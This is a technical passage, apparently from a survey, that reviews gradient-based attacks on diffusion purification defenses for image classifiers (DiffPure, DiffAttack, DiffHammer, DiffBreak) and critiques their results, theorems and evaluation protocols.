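σ² = (1 − α′) / (1 − α) · (1 − α/α′)

gives the random sampler of Ho and colleagues. The levels need not be neighbours, so the same network can remove the same total amount of noise in 100 calls or in 20.

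The surrogate attack uses this freedom as follows:

1. Add noise to the current image up to t*, exactly as the defense does.
2. Denoise it in a few large steps, keeping all the activations.
3. Classify the result and backpropagate the loss through the classifier and every one of those steps.
4. Average the gradients over 20 runs and take a PGD step.
5. When the attack ends, submit the image to the real defense, which takes its usual 100 steps.

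Unlike BPDA, this attack replaces the real purifier in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, which Athalye and colleagues had found ruined their attacks. But this substitute is much closer to the real purifier than the identity function is, because it uses the same network weights, starts from the same noisy image and follows the same equation with a coarser solver.

Neither the surrogate nor the adjoint method gives the exact gradient of the defended system. Apart from rounding, the surrogate gradient is the true derivative of a slightly different purifier, because each Jacobian is evaluated at an image the run visited. A small enough step along this gradient therefore raises the surrogate's loss, and an image that fools a 20-step purifier has a good chance of fooling the 100-step version. The adjoint method is meant to differentiate the defense's own equation, but it evaluates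 the Jacobians along a reconstructed path, so the resulting vector may not be the derivative of any function, and following it may not raise any loss.

### What changed when only the gradient changed

Lee and Kim attacked a fixed random sample of 512 CIFAR-10 images with PGD, using 200 updates and 20 EOT runs per update, at 8/255 and t* = 0.1. They varied only how they computed the gradient.

| Purifier | Steps in the defense | Gradient | Steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
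|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% ± 1.03 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% ± 1.44 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% ± 1.18 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% ± 1.02 |
| Deterministic version | 10 | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% ± 0.99 |
| Deterministic version | 10 | Full | 10 | 35.96% ± 0.89 |
| Deterministic version | 10 | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% ± 1.30 |

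The deterministic sampler gives the cleanest comparison because its ten steps fit in memory, so Lee and Kim could compute the full gradient. With the same purifier, images and attack, replacing the adjoint gradient with the full gradient lowered robust accuracy by 34.5 points. For DiffPure, replacing the adjoint gradient with the surrogate lowered it by 27.5 points. Even a four-step surrogate, a crude approximation of the 100-step defense, lowered robust accuracy by over 11 points more than the adjoint gradient did.

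Lee and Kim's adjoint figure for DiffPure doesn't seem to result from a fault in their setup. Nie and colleagues attacked the whole system with APGD, the improved PGD inside AutoAttack, and measured 75.91% robust accuracy, within two points of Lee and Kim's 74.38%. Nie and colleagues' headline figure was only 70.64% because they reported the lower result from two attack ensembles.

Vanishing gradients can't account for these results. Backpropagation through 10 or 20 denoising steps produced attacks that succeeded on about half of the images or more. The adjoint gradients were inaccurate, but they hadn't vanished either, since they lowered accuracy by some 15 points from about 90% on clean images. A gradient could in principle survive 20 steps and still vanish over the full 100. This is unlikely, because Li and colleagues measured 45.83% accuracy under attack with the full gradient over all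 100 steps. That is one point below the result with the 20-step surrogate, a difference within the spread of either measurement.

Coarser surrogates made weaker attacks on DiffPure, with accuracy rising from 46.84% to 62.93% as the attacker went from 20 steps to four. Against the deterministic version, four steps worked as well as the full ten. The difference may arise partly because the four-step surrogate imitated ten steps in the deterministic version but 100 in DiffPure. Randomness may also contribute. With the update above and the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, four steps add only about half as much fresh noise as 100 steps, measured by variance, so the attacker averages over a less random purifier than the defender runs.

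These figures also lower the estimated benefit of random sampling. Nie and colleagues found a 31-point advantage for the random sampler. When Lee and Kim attacked each sampler with the strongest gradients they used for it, the advantage was 11 points, and part of that may come from their use of a surrogate gradient against the random sampler.

### Two adjoint results for the deterministic sampler

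For the deterministic sampler, Lee and Kim's 70.47% under adjoint gradients is 30 points above the figure Nie and colleagues got with what looks like the same method. This gap needs explaining, because it is less clear why the adjoint gradient would have failed in 2023 if it was good enough in 2022.

Nie and colleagues used both versions of AutoAttack and noted that the standard one did more damage in a few cases, while Lee and Kim used only PGD. On DiffPure, though, the gap between the AutoAttack figure and the two single-attack figures was only four or five points, so the choice of attack probably explains a small part of the difference.

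The solver's step size is a more likely cause. Lee and Kim's deterministic sampler took steps of 0.01. Nie and colleagues report using a step size of 0.001 for their random equation in all experiments, but they don't mention the deterministic one separately. If the deterministic sampler used the same step size, its steps were ten times finer than Lee and Kim's. The adjoint error grows with the distance the image moves in one step. Around t = 0.1, a deterministic step of 0.01 moves each colour value by about 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1, nearly as far as fresh noise moves it in one step of DiffPure. If so, the adjoint gradient was tolerable for the deterministic sampler with fine steps and poor in the other three cases. This fits the accuracies, which were 39.86% in the first case and 70% or more in the others.

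Nie and colleagues also ran DiffPure with steps of 0.0001, which should have reduced the mismatch from fresh noise by a factor of about three, but robust accuracy barely changed. Either the remaining error was enough to spoil the attack, or there was also a problem that doesn't depend on step size, such as a bug in the code. We can't tell which from Lee and Kim's comparison.

### Why PGD did better than AutoAttack

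Lee and Kim compared PGD with AutoAttack on purifiers that used only five denoising steps in both the defense and the attack, so every gradient was exact. PGD generally succeeded on more images with both the random and the deterministic sampler, and its advantage grew as they added more noise before denoising. They concluded that PGD with EOT is the better test for diffusion purifiers.

Lee and Kim suspected from the start that attacks tuned on adversarially trained classifiers might not suit purifiers. One plausible reason is that AutoAttack halves its step size when progress stalls. An ordinary classifier gives the same loss each time for the same input, so a stall reflects a real lack of progress. With a random purifier, the loss varies from run to run, so the attack may halve its step because of an unlucky draw, or keep returning to a point whose loss was high only by chance. Plain PGD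 avoids both problems because it uses a fixed step and doesn't return to earlier points. More noise would make these problems worse, which is consistent with the gap between the two attacks growing with noise. PGD also had an advantage in the comparison because it ran for 200 updates and AutoAttack for 100.

The ranking of AutoAttack and PGD may therefore depend on the number of updates and the quality of the gradient. With adjoint gradients, AutoAttack had reduced DiffPure's accuracy more than PGD did.

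### Other purifiers and ImageNet

Lee and Kim also changed the attack on four other defenses whose published figures rested on approximate gradients:

| Defense | Gradient in the original evaluation | Gradient in Lee and Kim's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin purifier of Yoon and colleagues | BPDA | Full |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | BPDA | Surrogate with 24 of 144 denoising steps |
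| SODEF, a classifier with a stable differential-equation layer | Adjoint | Direct backpropagation |
| DISCO, which restores each pixel from its surroundings | BPDA | Full |

The purifier of Yoon and colleagues runs for at most eight steps, so an attacker has enough memory to compute the full gradient. Its 70.01% under BPDA therefore came from an approximation that memory limits did not require.

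GDMP is harder to attack because it noises and denoises the image four times, with 36 steps each way, and at every denoising step it pushes the image towards a noisy copy of the input. The surrogate keeps all four rounds and the 36 noising steps in each, but denoises in six steps instead of 36. An attacker who dropped rounds to save memory could easily underestimate how well the attack works, as the experiments on ImageNet show.

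Those experiments used an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, 200 noising steps (t* = 0.2) and gradients through at most ten network calls. The attack ran 20 updates instead of 200, with 20 EOT runs per update.

| Rounds in the defense | Clean accuracy | One-round attack | Two-round attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.80% | 19.84% | 26.84% |
| 2 | 59.06% | 27.85% | 25.00% |

In both rows, the attack with the right number of rounds lowered robust accuracy the most. Using the wrong number would have overstated robustness by seven points in one case and three in the other. Judged by the stronger attack in each row, a second round of purification raised robust accuracy by about five points and lowered clean accuracy by nearly six.

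The 19.84% is far below the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues reported for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The settings differ, most obviously in t* (0.15 for DiffPure), so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the gradient. The attack used only 20 updates, so the lower figure may still overstate the defense's robustness.

### The recommended protocol

Lee and Kim's procedure for testing a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 comes to this:

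1. Backpropagate directly through the purifier. Use the full gradient if it fits in memory, and otherwise a surrogate process.
2. Attack with PGD and EOT, with 200 updates, 20 runs per update and a step of 0.007 (about 1.8/255).
3. If the defense has several rounds or unusual settings, try several surrogate processes.
4. Run every resulting set of images through the real defense and report the lowest accuracy.

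A full experiment with gradients through 30 network calls took almost ten days on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. It computed two million gradients for 512 images, at about 0.4 seconds each. The 20-call surrogate for DiffPure needs backpropagation through 80,000 network calls per image, a fifth as many as the full gradient through the 100-step chain. At the same speed, the full chain would take about a month on that card. Checkpointing would remove the full gradient's memory limit but would not reduce the computing time.

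Later studies have disagreed over whether surrogate gradients are good enough. Li and colleagues call the adjoint attack flawed and say the surrogate attack is better but still does not compute the full gradient. They are right in principle, but on DiffPure using the full gradient made a difference of only about one point. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which proposes a way of adding noise during purification, uses surrogate gradients in all its experiments, citing Lee and Kim's finding that attacks using them are stronger than attacks using adjoint gradients. That finding compares the surrogate with a poor gradient, so it does not establish that a surrogate will come close to the full gradient on a new defense.

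### Gradual noise scheduling

Lee and Kim then used their findings about settings to design their own defense, gradual noise scheduling. It purifies the image in several rounds, using three noise levels and adding more noise in later rounds. The surrogates they used to attack it add 30, 50 and 125 steps of noise, which on the schedule of Ho and colleagues gives standard deviations of about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.39 per colour value. The largest permitted perturbation is 0.063 on the same scale. The early rounds can weaken the perturbation while keeping the picture almost intact, so the later rounds should have less of it left to hide.

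Lee and Kim attacked the defense on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with six surrogates. In the table, "125 / 5" means a round with 125 noising steps and five denoising steps.

| Rounds in the surrogate | Network calls | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 5, 50 / 5, 125 / 5, 125 / 5 | 20 | 56.80% ± 1.12 |
| 30 / 1, 50 / 1, 125 / 10 | 12 | 56.13% ± 1.04 |
| 30 / 1, 50 / 1, 125 / 5 | 7 | 55.82% ± 0.59 |
| 125 / 5, 125 / 5 | 10 | 62.73% ± 0.74 |
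| 125 / 10 | 10 | 60.16% ± 1.02 |
| 125 / 5 | 5 | 61.60% ± 0.63 |

Leaving out the light rounds weakened the attack by four to seven points. A single denoising step was enough for each light round, and using more calls gave no measurable improvement. Lee and Kim used the seven-call surrogate, which was the strongest by a small margin, to attack this defense on every dataset.

The resulting robust accuracy of 55.82% is nine points higher than DiffPure's 46.84%. The designers searched for the strongest attack on their own defense, but the figure is still an upper bound obtained with surrogates alone. On DiffPure, a more faithful surrogate kept improving the attack up to 20 steps, while here the accuracy was flat from seven calls to 20. The surrogates may have come close to the full gradient, or all three may have shared the same shortcoming.

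After the re-evaluation, diffusion purifiers no longer had the lead that Nie and colleagues had claimed for them. The best adversarially trained classifier in Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. DiffPure was now 18 points below that, and gradual noise scheduling was nine points below it.

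## DiffAttack and DiffHammer, attacks written for the purification process (2023 and 2024)

The attacks on DiffPure considered so far are designed to raise the classifier's loss, which depends only on the last image of the purification chain. DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, adds a second objective on the intermediate images. DiffHammer, published a year later, keeps the classifier's loss but changes how much each of the defense's random runs contributes to the gradient. Both attacks reduced DiffPure's robustness more than the attacks they were compared with did, although neither study isolates the effect of its main idea.

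### A loss at intermediate steps

A loss at the end of the chain reaches the input only through the whole product J₁ᵀ · … · J_Nᵀ · v. If the attacker adds a term that depends on sₖ, the image after step k, the gradient of that term is

J₁ᵀ · … · Jₖᵀ · uₖ,

where uₖ is the derivative of the term with respect to sₖ. A term on the image after the tenth denoising step therefore passes through ten network Jacobians, not 100. Kang and colleagues expected the long product to vanish or explode, so they wanted a signal that enters at many depths.

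The obvious signal would come from running the classifier on the intermediate images. But these images are noisy, and the classifier has learned only from clean ones. Training a classifier for each noise level would take too much computation. Kang and colleagues instead compare the two halves of the purification. The noising half produces an image xₜ at each time step t, and the denoising half later produces an image x′ₜ that should have the same noise level. The deviated-reconstruction loss is

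L_dev = E[ w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ],

where d is a distance between images and w(t) is a weight. The average E covers a sample of time steps and several random runs. The attack maximizes

L = L_cls + λ · L_dev,

where L_cls is the usual classification loss and λ sets the balance.

L_dev does not involve the label. Raising it makes the purifier reconstruct the image badly, but a bad reconstruction of a cat may still be classified as a cat. Kang and colleagues accept that L_dev does not repair the gradient of L_cls, but argue that a distorted reconstruction is more likely to be misclassified. They also warn that a large λ can lead the attack away from the decision boundary.

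A theorem is meant to support the loss. It bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of xₜ and x′ₜ for an attacked image, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap:

distance ≤ ½ √(S + C₁) + √(2 − 2·exp(−C₂ ‖δ‖²)) + ε.

Here S is the score network's error on the attacked image, δ is the perturbation, ε is the small reconstruction error on clean images, C₁ is a constant, and C₂ = 1 / (8(1 − α)). Kang and colleagues conclude that pushing the two halves apart implicitly raises S, so the network misjudges the data distribution. But a perturbation of 8/255 on every colour value makes the second term about 1.41 at t* = 0.1. Any distance of at most 1 then satisfies the inequality whatever S is, so the theorem does not support the conclusion for perturbations of this size.

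### The segment-wise backward pass

DiffAttack computes its gradients using checkpointing, with one step per segment. It reruns a denoising step f on its stored input x′ₜ₊₁, then takes the dot product of the output with a, the gradient of the loss with respect to x′ₜ. Differentiating the result, a · f(x′ₜ₊₁), with respect to x′ₜ₊₁ while holding a constant gives the gradient one step earlier. Where the deviated-reconstruction loss acts on an image, DiffAttack adds that loss's derivative to the gradient before moving on. The noising half works the same way.

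For a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images and 20 diffusion steps, ordinary backpropagation used 38.8 GB of memory and took 1.80 seconds per gradient, while the segment-wise method used 2.8 GB and took 1.82 seconds. Kang and colleagues attribute the small difference in time to the backward pass being much slower than the forward pass. With 1,000 steps, the segment-wise method used 3.9 GB and took 86 seconds.

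### What DiffAttack achieved

Kang and colleagues ran DiffAttack inside AutoAttack's framework, with 100 iterations, 20 EOT runs and λ = 1. The table compares it with the adjoint attack on DiffPure.

| Dataset and bound | Classifier | Clean | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 82.81% | 71.88% |
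| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 64.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07% | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07% | 81.25% | 75.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.68% | 80.60% | 70.31% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 31.25% |
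| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 32.81% |

DiffAttack reduced robust accuracy to 54.69% at 8/255 on a second purifier, which uses the discrete denoising update of Ho and colleagues instead of the stochastic differential equation. BPDA reduced it to 75.00%.

These figures may be less precise than they look. Kang and colleagues say that they used 512 images and averaged over three seeds, but all nine DiffAttack results in the table are whole multiples of 1/64 after rounding, which would be very unlikely with that design. If the attack ran on only 64 images, the standard error near 47% is about six points. An error of that size would not cast doubt on the 24-point drop in the first row, but it matters for smaller differences.

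Kang and colleagues also tested at which time steps the loss works best. Each version of the attack applied it at a third of the steps, drawn from the whole range, the least noisy third, or the noisiest third. Spreading the steps over the whole range lowered robust accuracy the most. Their explanations conflict. When they introduce the loss, they say that terms at large t relieve the vanishing-gradient problem because those terms are close to the input. When they explain the ablation, they say that terms at large t suffer from the problem and terms at small t do not. The chain rule supports the first explanation, since denoising starts at large t. But if vanishing gradients were the main obstacle, the loss should then have worked best at the noisiest steps, and it worked better when spread over the whole range.

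### The new loss or the correct gradient

DiffAttack changed at least three things from the adjoint attack. It added L_dev, replaced adjoint gradients with backpropagated ones, and kept optimizing an image after one random run had misclassified it, since a single misclassification may be luck. A run with λ = 0 would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the other changes, but Kang and colleagues report only λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, which gave 54.69%, 46.88% and 53.12%. If the sample was 64 images, the result at λ = 1 differs from the other two by five and four images.

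Results from other papers suggest that the intermediate loss is not needed. Plain PGD without it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84% with the surrogate gradients of Lee and Kim and to 45.83% with the full gradient of Li and colleagues. DiffAttack reduced it to 46.88% on the same classifier architecture. On ImageNet with 200 noising steps, robust accuracy was 26.83% under DiffAttack and 19.84% under Lee and Kim's plain one-round PGD attack, though the two purifiers may have taken different numbers of denoising steps.

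Lee and Kim, however, also ran AutoAttack on DiffPure with surrogate gradients, which left 63.60% robust accuracy. DiffAttack uses much the same algorithm and lowered accuracy by a further 17 points, so something in it improved on AutoAttack, possibly the new loss, the more exact gradient or the continued optimization.

The DiffHammer experiments compare AutoAttack using the deviated-reconstruction loss with plain PGD, both backpropagating through the purifier. On DiffPure at 8/255, average robust accuracy was 57.60% under AutoAttack with this loss and 52.73% under PGD. Kassis and colleagues go further and conclude that DiffAttack's additions disrupt the optimization. They argue that an ordinary attack with accurate gradients already steers the denoising network towards misclassified images, so a separate objective for the intermediate steps interferes. Most of the drop from 70.64% therefore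 probably comes from better gradients, and the loss at best makes up for a weakness of AutoAttack on random defenses.

### The gradient dilemma

EOT averages gradients over random runs on the assumption that one perturbation can fool most of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* (2024) that this assumption fails for diffusion purifiers. Different draws of noise may produce purified images with different weaknesses, so attacking one run may undo the attack on another. They call this the gradient dilemma.

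An example with one number shows how it can happen. Let r be the strength of some fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the image, between −8 and 8. On 60% of the defense's runs, group A, the loss is −(r − 6)², and the classifier is wrong when r is at least 4. On the other 40%, group B, the loss is −(r + 6)², and the classifier is wrong when r is −4 or less. The average gradient is

−2 · [ 0.6 (r − 6) + 0.4 (r + 6) ] = −2 (r − 1.2),

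so an EOT attack climbs to r = 1.2 and stops. At that point the classifier is right on every run. An attacker who ignored group B would reach r = 6 and succeed on 60% of runs. Averaging over more runs would not help, because the average gradient is already exact.

A theorem in the DiffHammer study generalizes this case. It assumes each group's loss is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. If the best perturbations for the two groups lie far enough apart, the combined loss is never higher than the maximum that one group contributes alone. However, this bound also holds at the perturbation that is best for group A, so it does not prove that the selective attack fools more runs than the EOT attack.

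The concavity assumption is also doubtful. Suppose the classifier's margin, the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong one, is 4 − r in group A and 4 + r in group B. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(r−4)) for A and log(1 + e^(−r−4)) for B. Both curves are convex, so their average has no peak in the middle. Runs in which the classifier is already confident contribute almost no gradient, so the average gradient moves the attack towards A until it reaches r = 8, where it succeeds on 60% of runs. Whether EOT gets stuck on a real purifier therefore depends on the shape of the loss, which can only be determined by experiment.

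Wang and colleagues sorted the gradients from real purifiers into two groups, which pointed in clearly different directions. This is suggestive, although sorting gradients into groups tends to produce groups that differ. The paper also proposes a possible cause, based on a toy dataset in which one class consists of two separate clusters. Images between the clusters received conflicting gradients, depending on which cluster the added noise moved them towards. Similarly, an attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog may do better to aim for one breed than for all breeds at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying reasons are not fully understood.

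### Selecting the vulnerable runs

DiffHammer tries to find the largest set of runs that a single perturbation can fool, and to take its gradient from those. The algorithm is a form of expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating group membership and optimizing for the current estimate. One iteration works as follows:

1. Purify the current image ten times and classify each result. For each run i, record the loss Lᵢ and its gradient vᵢ with respect to the purified image.
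2. Find a common change Δ to the purified images that maximizes the sum of σ(Lᵢ + Δ · vᵢ), where σ rises from 0 to 1. The term Lᵢ + Δ · vᵢ is a linear estimate of the run's loss after the change, so the sum estimates how many runs the change would fool.
3. Give each run the weight qᵢ = σ(Lᵢ + Δ · vᵢ).
4. Combine the gradients with these weights, pass the result back through the purifier, and update the image with AutoAttack's version of PGD.

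Step 2 needs no further calls to any network. In the example with groups A and B, a change that suits A gains six of the ten runs, and one that suits B gains four. The algorithm would choose A, give the runs in B a weight near zero, and move towards r = 6. If all runs share a weakness, all the weights are close to 1 and the method reduces to EOT.

DiffHammer also blends each new gradient with the previous ones. In iteration t, the new gradient has a weight of t^(−0.5), or one fifth in iteration 25. This in effect averages over many more than ten runs, so some of DiffHammer's advantage may come from less noisy gradients rather than selection. Wang and colleagues tested several settings of the blending and the number of runs, but they do not report a version that weights the runs equally and keeps everything else unchanged.

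### Gradient grafting

The weighted gradient with respect to the input is q₁J₁ᵀv₁ + … + q₁₀J₁₀ᵀv₁₀, where Jᵢ here stands for the Jacobian of the whole purifier in run i. Computing it exactly takes ten backward passes through the purifier. Gradient grafting replaces all ten Jacobians with that of one representative run, Ĵ:

q₁J₁ᵀv₁ + … + q₁₀J₁₀ᵀv₁₀ ≈ Ĵᵀ (q₁v₁ + … + q₁₀v₁₀).

The attacker adds up the gradients at the purified images, since these gradients take little compute, and then makes a single backward pass through the purifier using one representative run. DiffHammer picks the run whose own one-step attack would fool the most runs, according to the same linear estimate. BPDA with the identity goes further and uses no Jacobian.

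This shortcut treats the runs as similar in how they respond to the input, although the gradient dilemma arises from their differences. Even so, one run's Jacobian worked almost as well as ten. On DiffPure at 8/255, backpropagating through all ten runs lowered average robust accuracy by only a further 3.5 points and took about ten times as long. Leaving out the purifier's Jacobian altogether raised robust accuracy by 27.4 points, to about the same level as under BPDA, so the attack does need a Jacobian from the purifier.

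### Resubmission risk

A random defense can give different answers to the same image, so an attacker who fails can simply submit the image again. If each submission succeeds with probability p, and the defense draws fresh noise each time, the probability of at least one success in M submissions is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If each submission succeeds with probability p = 0.2, ten submissions all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. With five submissions, the attacker succeeds at least once about 67% of the time. Wang and colleagues give the example of logging in, where one success may be enough and a face recognition system may allow five attempts.

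The average success rate over a test set does not determine this risk. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of single submissions. If it always works on one fifth of the images and never on the rest, ten submissions per image still break only 20%. If each submission has a one-in-five chance on every image, ten submissions per image break about 89%. One run per image cannot distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M submissions requires at least M runs per image, and that the natural estimate from fewer runs is too high on average.

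Wang and colleagues therefore evaluate each attacked image ten times, which they call N-evaluation. They say the extra information requires almost no additional computation, because the ten runs that test one iteration's image also supply the gradients for the next.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* had already warned that randomness can make a defense more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. It advises defenders to avoid randomness where they can, and otherwise to also evaluate a deterministic version. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same image to a deterministic defense. A defender who wants to keep the randomness could classify several purified copies and take a majority vote, an approach Kassis and colleagues later tested.

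### Results for one submission and for ten

The table gives results on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with a WideResNet-70-16. "One" is the accuracy averaged over ten runs per image, and "ten" is the share of images that the system classified correctly in all ten runs.

| Attack | DiffPure, one | DiffPure, ten | GDMP, one | GDMP, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% | 93.26% | 83.79% |
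| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| AutoAttack with L_dev | 57.60% | 33.79% | 52.83% | 37.70% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

Nearly a quarter of unaltered images are misclassified at least once in ten runs through DiffPure, so part of the resubmission risk exists without any attack. With ten submissions, even BPDA lowers DiffPure's accuracy more than DiffHammer does with one. The images also differ considerably in vulnerability. If DiffHammer had the same 57% chance of success on every image, almost none would be classified correctly in all ten submissions, but 22.66% were.

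DiffHammer came within 10% of the best attack's result on DiffPure after about 20 iterations, while PGD did not get there in 150. The ten-point gap between the two attacks is smaller when DiffHammer is compared with the best PGD results from other work. Wang and colleagues ran PGD in up to three restarts of 50 iterations, while Li and colleagues used 200 iterations and reached 45.83%, three points above DiffHammer. The defenses also differ, since DiffPure takes 20 denoising steps in the DiffHammer tests instead of 100. Li and colleagues found that taking fewer steps with the random sampler reduces robustness, which would make the shortened DiffPure an easier target.

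Two baselines raise further doubts about how much selection matters. DMI, an older attack that randomly transforms the input to find perturbations that transfer between models, left 45.64% on DiffPure, which closed most of the gap between PGD and DiffHammer without selecting any runs. Adjoint gradients left 58.61%, only six points more than PGD with backpropagated gradients, whereas Lee and Kim measured a gap of 27.5 points. The shorter purification chain and different attack settings may explain some of this disagreement, but how much adjoint gradients weaken the attack evidently depends on the setup.

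DiffHammer's scoring may also make the defenses look weaker than they are. The published algorithm returns the lowest robustness seen over all iterations. If it takes this minimum separately for each image, chance alone can lower the reported robustness. For example, an image with a constant 20% chance of misclassification per run would have about an 81% chance, over 50 iterations, of at least one batch of ten runs with five or more errors. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the robustness figures, provided that Wang and colleagues scored every attack the same way.

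Selection helped most on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognized ImageNet classes. On 256 images at 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy with one submission was 54.30% under PGD and 38.36% under DiffHammer. With ten submissions, it was 46.88% and 31.25%. Selection helped much less on LM, a purifier that adjusts the image in five optimization steps to make it more probable under a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LM's robust accuracy was 17.99% under PGD and 16.15% under DiffHammer.

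DiffHammer's advantage mostly disappeared when the classifier behind the purifier was adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues combined DiffPure with a classifier that has 60.0% robust accuracy without purification. The four attacks left robust accuracy between 51.75% and 53.65% for one submission, and DiffHammer was the weakest by a small margin. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shrinks the classifier's gradients, so that conflicting runs interfere less. They tested two such classifiers with three purifiers. In five of the six combinations, the strongest attack left lower robust accuracy than the classifier had without purification, and in the sixth it left the same accuracy.

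## DiffBreak, corrected gradients and repeated classification (2024 to 2025)

By 2024 it was unclear whether the published attacks on diffusion purifiers used correct gradients, and how many times an evaluator should run a random defense before counting an image as safe. Kassis and colleagues addressed both questions with DiffBreak, a toolkit for attacking these purifiers, and published the final version at NeurIPS in 2025. They also claim to prove that the theory behind diffusion purification fails, but the proof supports a weaker conclusion. Much of the drop in their headline figures comes from counting failures more strictly rather than from better gradients.

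### What the theorem establishes

The theoretical case for diffusion purifiers starts from an idealized model. If the score were exact, the purified image x̂ for an input x would follow

Pr(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp( −α ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) ),

where p is the density of natural images and α is the signal factor at t*. An image unlike any natural picture has a p(x̂) close to zero, so the purifier should almost never produce one. Kassis and colleagues object that the score comes from a trained network, which an attacker's input can mislead like any other network. Their argument then runs as follows:

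1. The attacker wants to raise Q(x), the probability that the classifier assigns to wrong labels, averaged over the purifier's random draws.
2. Each set of draws sends the image along some path of intermediate images. So Q(x) is an integral over all paths, in which each path contributes w(x̂) · Pr(path | x). Here w(x̂) is the probability of a wrong label for the image x̂ at the end of the path.
3. The classifier is fixed, so w(x̂) depends on x̂ alone. Differentiating with respect to x changes only the other factor, the probability of each path.
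4. The input and the random draws together determine the path. The same gradient therefore equals the average, over the draws, of the gradient that backpropagation through the classifier and purifier returns. This is what EOT estimates.
5. An ordinary EOT attack thus makes paths that end in misclassified images more probable. Kassis and colleagues conclude that it targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, and that the purified images come to follow an adversarial distribution.

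The proof assumes that the attacker has exact gradients and enough runs for the average to be accurate, and that the functions are smooth enough for the derivative and the integral to be swapped. It covers an attack that lowers the probability of the correct label, and Kassis and colleagues extend it to other losses by intuition.

The first four steps are sound, but they hold for any random preprocessing, including a blur of random width. A fixed classifier changes its answer only if its input changes, so every successful attack on f(g(x)) works by changing the output of g. The gradient in step 4 also passes through the classifier, which determines which changes help the attack. Saying that the attack targets the diffusion model "rather than" the classifier is one interpretation of the equation, because its two sides are equal.

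The theorem's wording is also stronger than its content. The attack leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged, although Kassis and colleagues write that it modifies the model's parameters. In their notation, "parameters" can mean the network's behaviour on the images it receives. In DiffPure, the input directly affects only the noisy image at the start of the denoising path, and each later step depends on the current image and fresh noise. The attacker therefore slightly shifts the mean of the distribution of starting images, and whether this changes the label depends on the denoiser.

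It is still unclear whether the purified images are unnatural. The argument does not depend on the network's errors, so it would also hold for an exact score. In that case the attacker could still steer the output towards natural images of another class, or natural images that the classifier gets wrong. It is also unclear how far a perturbation of 8/255 can shift the output. A purifier that returned the same picture for every input would satisfy all the assumptions, yet its gradient would be zero and the attack would achieve nothing.

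It is also unclear whether the EOT gradient leads to the best attack. Kassis and colleagues infer from the theorem that the extra components of DiffAttack and DiffHammer are unnecessary. But in the two-group example from the previous section, the averaged gradient is exact, and the attack still stops at a point where the classifier is correct on every run. How vulnerable these purifiers are can only be determined by experiment.

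### Errors in earlier gradient code

DiffBreak computes gradients with a module called DiffGrad, which uses checkpointing and stores the image at every step. Kassis and colleagues list five problems in earlier attacks. They measured most of these by comparing a faulty gradient g′ with the corrected gradient g on a single CIFAR-10 image, using the relative error ‖g − g′‖ / ‖g‖.

The least surprising problem is that earlier attacks averaged gradients over too few EOT runs (10 to 20), partly because standard attack code purified the copies one after another. DiffGrad purifies them together, which makes 128 runs practical on CIFAR-10. In the test, the spread between repeated gradient estimates shrank until about 64 runs and then levelled off. This is sampling error rather than a bug, and its effect on robust accuracy may be small, since Li and colleagues saw no measurable gain from increasing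 the runs from 20 to 40.

A second problem concerns the time value that the denoising network receives with the image. The solver library torchsde converts the start time into its own number format before counting down. If the checkpointing code counts down in ordinary floating-point numbers, rounding makes its times differ slightly from the solver's, so the backward pass evaluates the network at the wrong times. The relative error of the gradient exceeded 90% from t* = 0.03 and reached 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.

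Kassis and colleagues interpret the 100% error as a gradient nearly at right angles to the correct one. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give an error of 141%. An error of 100% fits a gradient of the right length that is 60 degrees off, or one that is close to zero. Such a large effect from rounding is surprising in a smooth network, and one image is weak evidence for it. It is also uncertain which earlier attacks had the fault, because Kassis and colleagues say only that several implementations "likely" rely on torchsde.

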